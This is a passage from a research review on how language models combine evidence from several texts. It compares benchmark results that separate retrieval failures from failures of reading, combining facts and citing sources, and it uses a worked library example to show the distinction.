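| Experiment | Questions | Texts needed | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues | MuSiQue | Two to four | Number of distractor texts |
| Zhang and colleagues | MuSiQue, NeoQA | Two | Position of the supporting texts |
| Dhara and Sheth | SQuAD, HotpotQA | One for SQuAD, two intended for HotpotQA | Length |
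| *MUDDLE* | Questions on PDF documents | One | Number and similarity of distractors |
| Repantis and colleagues | SQuAD | One | Similarity of distractors |
| *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* | Planted sentences | One | Length, a second sentence, contradiction |
| Chen and colleagues | Counting and adding | Every entry | Number and length of entries |

Only the counting tasks vary how many texts a question needs, and in those tasks each added text also adds something to count. To test whether needing a second source makes a question harder by itself, a researcher has to compare a version with the facts in one text to a version with the same facts split across two, keeping the question and the total amount of text the same.

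*SMMBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents use a memory of text and images from many sources, compares two versions of each question. In the original, the evidence is spread over several sources. For the second version, the team moved all the evidence into one source, swapping each evidence passage with another passage to keep the total amount of material the same, and lightly edited the surrounding text to read smoothly. All three systems scored lower when the evidence was spread out, and this held across task types. The team concludes that the difficulty comes from coordinating reasoning across sources that arose independently, not from reading more.

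This is the most direct evidence for the stronger claim, and it points the opposite way from the MADQA scores, but it has another possible explanation. Moving all the evidence into one source probably also brings the passages closer together, and a system that searches its memory then has to find only one source. The lower scores could therefore reflect failures to find the evidence more than failures to combine it. Giving the model all the texts at once would help to separate these two kinds of failure.

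An experiment based on the library example could change even less. The notice would come directly before the newspaper report, and the sentence "Rosa Vale grew up in Porto" would be the last sentence of the notice in one version and the first sentence of the report in the other. Only the boundary between the texts would move. Any difference in accuracy on Q2 would then come from the boundary and how the reader interprets it, such as whether the reader takes both texts to be about the same Rosa Vale.

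The experiment would not need to be large, because every question serves as its own comparison. If p is the share of questions that a model gets right in one version but not in the other, and the source gap is small, the 95% margin on the gap over n questions is about:

margin = 1.96 × √(p/n)

If 15% of the answers change between versions, about 230 questions are enough for a margin of ±5 points. If each group had different questions and accuracy were around 80%, the same margin would take about 490 questions per group.

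## Where models fail: finding, combining and attributing evidence

The systems in *SMMBench* scored lower when the evidence lay in several sources, but a score doesn't show which step failed. To find out, researchers ask the question again and give the model only the supporting passages (the gold evidence). If the answer is now right, the model had probably failed to find the evidence. If it is still wrong, the model failed to read or combine the evidence correctly, or the answer key is faulty.

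The comparison somewhat overstates search failures, because supplying only the gold evidence also removes the distractors. A model that had opened the right page but copied a number from the wrong one would also score higher.

### Finding the evidence

*Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) measures how much a single missing page lowers accuracy. It tests Qwen3-VL-8B on multi-page questions from MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark on 135 documents with text, tables and figures. The model's accuracy was 39.2% with all the gold pages for each question, 18.5% without the gold page that a search program had ranked lowest, and 15.9% without the highest-ranked gold page.

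This is a kind of leave-one-out test. With a page missing, the model still kept 41% to 47% of its original accuracy. Some of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but others suggest that annotators had marked pages a reader didn't need.

*VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,452 questions about PDF documents. Each model saw the gold pages, the three pages that a search program ranked highest, or every page. Models read documents of more than eight pages in batches and then combined their findings. A second model judged the answers and gave half credit for partly correct ones.

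| Model | Gold pages | Every page | Three retrieved pages | Loss from reading every page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7% | 79.1% | 74.9% | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.2% | 78.9% | 74.9% | 2.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.2% | 75.4% | 72.5% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0% | 56.0% | 59.4% | 18.0 |
| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 73.9% | 53.2% | 66.4% | 20.7 |

MUSE Glimmer 30B is 8 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 when both have the gold pages and 26 points behind when both read everything. Most of the 26-point gap therefore comes from locating the evidence. The losses on long documents are probably larger than those in the table, because more than a quarter of the test questions concern a one-page chart, which requires no search.

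Search also gets worse when a question needs more pages. One search program ranked 85.2% of the gold pages in its top three results for questions with one gold page, but 70.0% for questions with two or more. A multi-source item needs at least two passages, so weak search widens the source gap even if the model combines texts perfectly.

The effect of a search failure on scores depends on the model. When the three retrieved pages lacked a gold page, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored 35 to 39 points below their gold-page results. When no gold page was missing, they lost 1.9 to 4.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 points even with every gold page in its input. In 87% of the errors the two Gemini models made with every gold page present, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it.

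### Combining pages once the search is over

In *SciEGQA*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) compared questions by how their evidence is laid out. Annotators drew boxes around the paragraphs, tables and figures in 80 scientific papers. Experts then wrote 1,623 questions, chose the boxes needed to answer each one, and checked that every chosen box was necessary. The table gives the average accuracy of 11 models.

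| What the model received | Evidence in one region | Several regions of one page | Several pages | Gap between one region and several pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole paper | 40.5% | 37.2% | 29.1% | 11.4 |
| The pages with the evidence | 71.0% | 70.7% | 64.7% | 6.3 |
| Only the boxed regions | 76.9% | 76.0% | 69.7% | 7.2 |

Models given the whole paper scored 11.4 points lower on multi-page questions than on single-region ones. When models were given the boxed regions and didn't have to search, the gap was 7.2 points. The relative gap shrank much more, from 28% to 9%, because accuracy on whole papers is so low to begin with.

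The remaining gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The benchmark has about 750 single-region questions and 320 multi-page ones, so the 95% margin would be about ±5.9 points even if all 11 models always gave the same answers. But the two groups contain different questions, and the multi-page ones may also be harder in other ways. Having to combine several regions of one page lowered scores by less than a point, so the number of pieces of evidence does not explain the gap.

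A smaller test in the same paper found almost no gap. Given the boxed regions for 100 questions of each kind, Qwen3.5-27B scored 92% on single-region questions and 90% on multi-page ones. The margin of error on that difference is about ±8 points, so a gap of 7 points is still possible. The small test also used one model as judge, while the main test took a majority vote of five. Qwen3.5-27B scored 90.3% overall in the small test and 77.0% in the main one, perhaps because the single judge was more lenient.

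*Locating Failure* found a much larger gap with gold pages, and it did not shrink as models grew. The smallest Qwen3-VL, with 2 billion parameters, scored 51.0% on single-hop questions and 29.0% on multi-hop ones, while the 32-billion version scored 74.4% and 49.9%. The paper concludes that larger models use evidence better in general but still have extra difficulty integrating it. Much of that difficulty could be ordinary accumulation of errors, since the product rule predicts about 55% for two steps at the larger model's single-hop accuracy.

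When models still answer incorrectly with the gold evidence, they have often misread a single page. Tables from financial reports were the hardest material in VELD-QA, and GPT-5.4 answered only 27.7% of the questions on them correctly when given the gold pages. When Sourati and colleagues added a hand-made transcription of the tables, its score rose to 68.5%. Most of VELD-QA's table questions need only one page, so these errors have little to do with combining evidence.

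All three studies use pages of one document, which limits what they show about independent texts. Missing a page should hurt performance there too, because a reader who lacks half the evidence can't complete the answer. The difficulty of search may not apply, since MADQA's agents often did better when the pages came from different documents. The 7-point gap in combining is the result least likely to apply, because pages of one paper, unlike separate texts, rarely require a reader to match names or track who made each claim.

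### Combining facts from memory

A model can sometimes answer a question like Q2 (where did the person who runs the library grow up?) without any text, if it learned both facts in training. In 2022, Press and colleagues introduced a measure of how often this fails, the *compositionality gap*. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes it as failure on two-hop questions despite success on the single facts behind them. As a formula:

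compositionality gap = combined questions missed although the model knows every fact / all combined questions for which it knows every fact

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two older models on MQuAKE, a set of questions that link two to four facts. For 1,029 two-hop questions, Llama 3-8B correctly answered both underlying single-fact questions, but it missed 420 of the combined questions, a compositionality gap of 41%. With three or four hops the gap was 59%. GPT-J-6B had gaps of 56%, 73% and 81% for two, three and four hops.

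A source gap includes errors caused by facts the model never had. The compositionality gap is meant to exclude these errors, but Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Composition Collapse* that some remain, because a model can answer a single-fact question correctly once by luck. They counted a fact as known only if the model answered several rewordings of the question consistently. This rule removed 15% to 44% of the cases that the usual method accepts and lowered the measured failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 points.

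Some failures remained under the stricter rule. Three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters reliably recalled 88% to 90% of the facts but differed on questions that combine two dates, such as whether the telephone or flight came first. Qwen3-8B missed none of 17, Qwen2.5-7B missed 3 of 25, and DeepHermes-3 missed 9 of 19. The samples are tiny, but the difference between Qwen3-8B and DeepHermes-3 is too large to attribute to chance.

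A correct answer from memory doesn't prove that a model combined separate facts, because it may have seen the combined fact in training. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in models, describes a study in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three once such shortcuts were removed. For *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers avoided the shortcut by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts that no earlier text could contain. The models could not combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with a natural one.

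A controlled training study, *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), found much the same with facts about 100,000 people. Models could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday when asked separately, but could rarely give the birthday when the question named only the person and asked for their friend's birthday.

Newer models do better on facts they learned in ordinary training. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning. Each type of question had many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score under 5%.

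| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning cannot be fully turned off, so Greenblatt counted any response that included reasoning as wrong, though there is a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected.

### How the steps run through a model's layers

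A language model passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer refines the result of the one below. The simplest account of two-hop recall is that early layers retrieve the linking fact (Rosa Vale) and later layers use it to retrieve the answer (Porto). Pan and colleagues report evidence for this account, including a study in which many failures occurred because the model retrieved the linking fact too late, leaving too few layers for the second step. Researchers corrected some of these errors by feeding the late result back into an earlier layer.

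Liu and colleagues tested whether models answering longer chains of questions still find the linking facts before the final answer. They copied a model's internal state at a given layer into a second prompt and recorded which names the model then produced. With two hops, the linking fact became readable first, as expected. On four-hop questions that Llama 3-8B answered correctly, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first linking fact at layer 5.6. They suggest that the early layers recall many related facts at once and the later ones select among them. Their evidence comes from two small, old models, and a model may not use the answer that is readable in an early layer when it responds.

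### Recall compared with reading

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) compared how well models combine facts from memory and from the prompt. They built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, and switched off written reasoning. For the memory test, they used only chains whose individual facts the model could recall. For the reading test, they put the facts in the prompt with invented names, along with 16 similar chains as distractors.

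With two hops, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron combined every chain correctly when the prompt gave the facts, but only 37% to 64% of chains when they had to recall the facts from memory. With three hops, they still scored at least 94% from the prompt. With six hops, they scored 4% to 29% from the prompt and 2% to 6% from memory. Their six-hop scores were highest, at 36% to 71%, when the prompt gave the facts under their real names, so that they could use both the prompt and their memory.

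The advantage of reading has limits even at two hops. In another test, the prompt listed the connections in a network of 50 to 60 points. The same three models named a direct neighbour of a given point 99% to 100% of the time, but a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. Finding a point two steps away requires more than following one chain, because each point has about three neighbours on average and the model has to rule out points with a shorter route.

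Weaker models can also fail to combine facts they are given. *Composition Collapse* tested Qwen2.5-7B on invented facts about kinship, positions and numbers. The model answered all the component questions correctly in 36 of 165 cases. The paper reports that the model missed the combined question in 88.9% of those 36, but its breakdown by question type adds up to 28 of 36, or 78%, which is still high.

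Reading is easier than recall because every layer can attend to the notice and the newspaper report. A model working from memory has to retrieve the second fact in whatever layers remain after the first. Written reasoning removes much of this disadvantage. Once a model has written "Rosa Vale runs the library", the name is part of the text, and the model can use all its layers for the second step. In the *Composition Collapse* tests, written reasoning cut the remaining failures to between a third and a fifth.

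Even text with no relevant information helps somewhat. When Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop score rose from 46% to 60%, possibly because the extra text lets the model do more computation before answering.

Most current models write out their reasoning, so a compositionality gap measured without written reasoning predicts little about how they handle two short texts they are given. The gap matters more when a system must answer immediately or when the texts omit a needed fact.

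### Crediting sources and handling conflicts

*DuSE-Bench* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on material from separate sources. Its 1,000 tasks simulate an assistant working with a user over many sessions, as the user revises instructions and new versions of documents appear. In 700 of the tasks, the assistant needs both the user's earlier messages and the documents. The researchers scored each response's content, type and citations separately. The main tests used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model by current standards, with 11 ways of supplying the messages and documents.

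In one of these setups, a search program picked the ten most relevant items from the messages and documents together. The model got the content right in 64.0% of the tasks that needed only messages, 58.7% of those that needed only documents and 52.0% of those that needed both. If the first two groups are the same size, their combined score is about 9 points higher than the score on tasks that needed both. In the two setups that kept the most recent text instead of searching, this gap was no more than 1.5 points in either direction. This suggests that search contributed to the gap, although a task that needs only documents may still draw on several of them.

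Depending on the setup, 79% to 92% of responses with correct content did not cite all the necessary evidence. For correct responses to two-source tasks in the joint-search setup, citations had an F1 of 46.3% for messages and 4.3% for documents. In one news task, the user had set a threshold of 350 and a document reported a total of 365. The model correctly said that the total was over the threshold, but it cited only the user's rule and an earlier chat reply that repeated the total, and not the document.

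Poor search probably explains much of this. The search returned only 6.6% of the document passages that the two-source tasks need, and a model can't cite a passage it never received. The model could still answer correctly when an earlier message had repeated the fact. In the library example, an assistant that had mentioned the 10 o'clock opening in last week's chat could answer Q3 without seeing the newspaper report, but it couldn't cite the report.

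Cheng and colleagues then replaced the search results with gold evidence.

| Gold evidence supplied | Change in content accuracy |
|---|---|
| Messages only | −3.1 points |
| Documents only | +9.6 points |
| Both | +13.8 points, to 68.6% |

Supplying both sources gained 7.3 points more than the 6.5-point total of the two separate changes (95% interval 3.4 to 11.2). This is expected if the tasks need both sources, because a user's rule is of little use without the fact it applies to. Even with both kinds of gold evidence, the model got the content wrong in 31.4% of the tasks.

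The tasks also test what a model does when sources disagree. The model should answer the question if a date, version, scope or stated priority settles which claim applies, and otherwise report the conflict. In Q4 (why do the texts give different opening times?), the dates explain the disagreement, so the model should answer. If neither library text had a date, it should give both times and say that they conflict.

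Models tended to answer directly even when a task called for reporting a conflict, asking the user a question or saying that evidence was missing. In the joint-search setup, the model gave a direct answer in 64% to 88% of these tasks, depending on which of the three responses was right.

A model can fail even when its input contains the evidence it needs. In one comparison, the researchers kept the document passages the same but replaced the recent messages with the whole conversation. The model then classified seven more conflict tasks correctly, although the recent messages had already included every message those tasks needed. In another task, the model's input stated that some work had moved from a pilot phase to release, but the model still gave instructions for the pilot.

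### Which failures count against comprehension

The share of errors that gold evidence removes is a rough measure of how many errors are due to search and distraction. Claude Opus 5.5 lost 20.9% of the marks on VELD-QA when it read every page and 18.3% with the gold pages, so about an eighth of its losses can be attributed to search and distraction. For MUSE Glimmer 30B, the share was 44%. On SciEGQA's multi-page questions, the share averaged 57% across the 11 models.

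The remaining errors need a further test, in which the model answers the component questions using the same texts. The table shows this test for the library questions.

| What the model does | Evidence for the diagnosis | The failure counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Misses Q3 (by how many hours did Saturday opening move?) without opening the report | Answers correctly when it receives both texts | Search |
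| Misses Q3 because it takes 10 o'clock for 10 at night | Also misses the question of when the report says the library opens | Comprehension of one text |
| Gives both opening times but says they are two hours apart | Answers both component questions correctly | Arithmetic |
| Knows from the texts who runs the library and where Rosa Vale grew up, but misses Q2 | Answers both component questions correctly | Comprehension across texts |
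| Gives both times and both dates, but can't explain the difference in Q4 | Answers all the component questions correctly | Comprehension across texts |
| Answers Q4 correctly but cites only the report | The notice was in its input | Attribution |
| Answers Q4 correctly but cites only the report | The notice was not in its input | Search |
| Misses Q2 without any text, although it can recall both facts | Answers correctly when it receives both texts | Combining from memory |

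A model that misreads the report has failed at comprehension, but it would lose the same marks on a single-source item about the report. Only the two failures of comprehension across texts support the claim that a second source by itself makes reading harder, and even those need to be compared with results on a matched single-source version.
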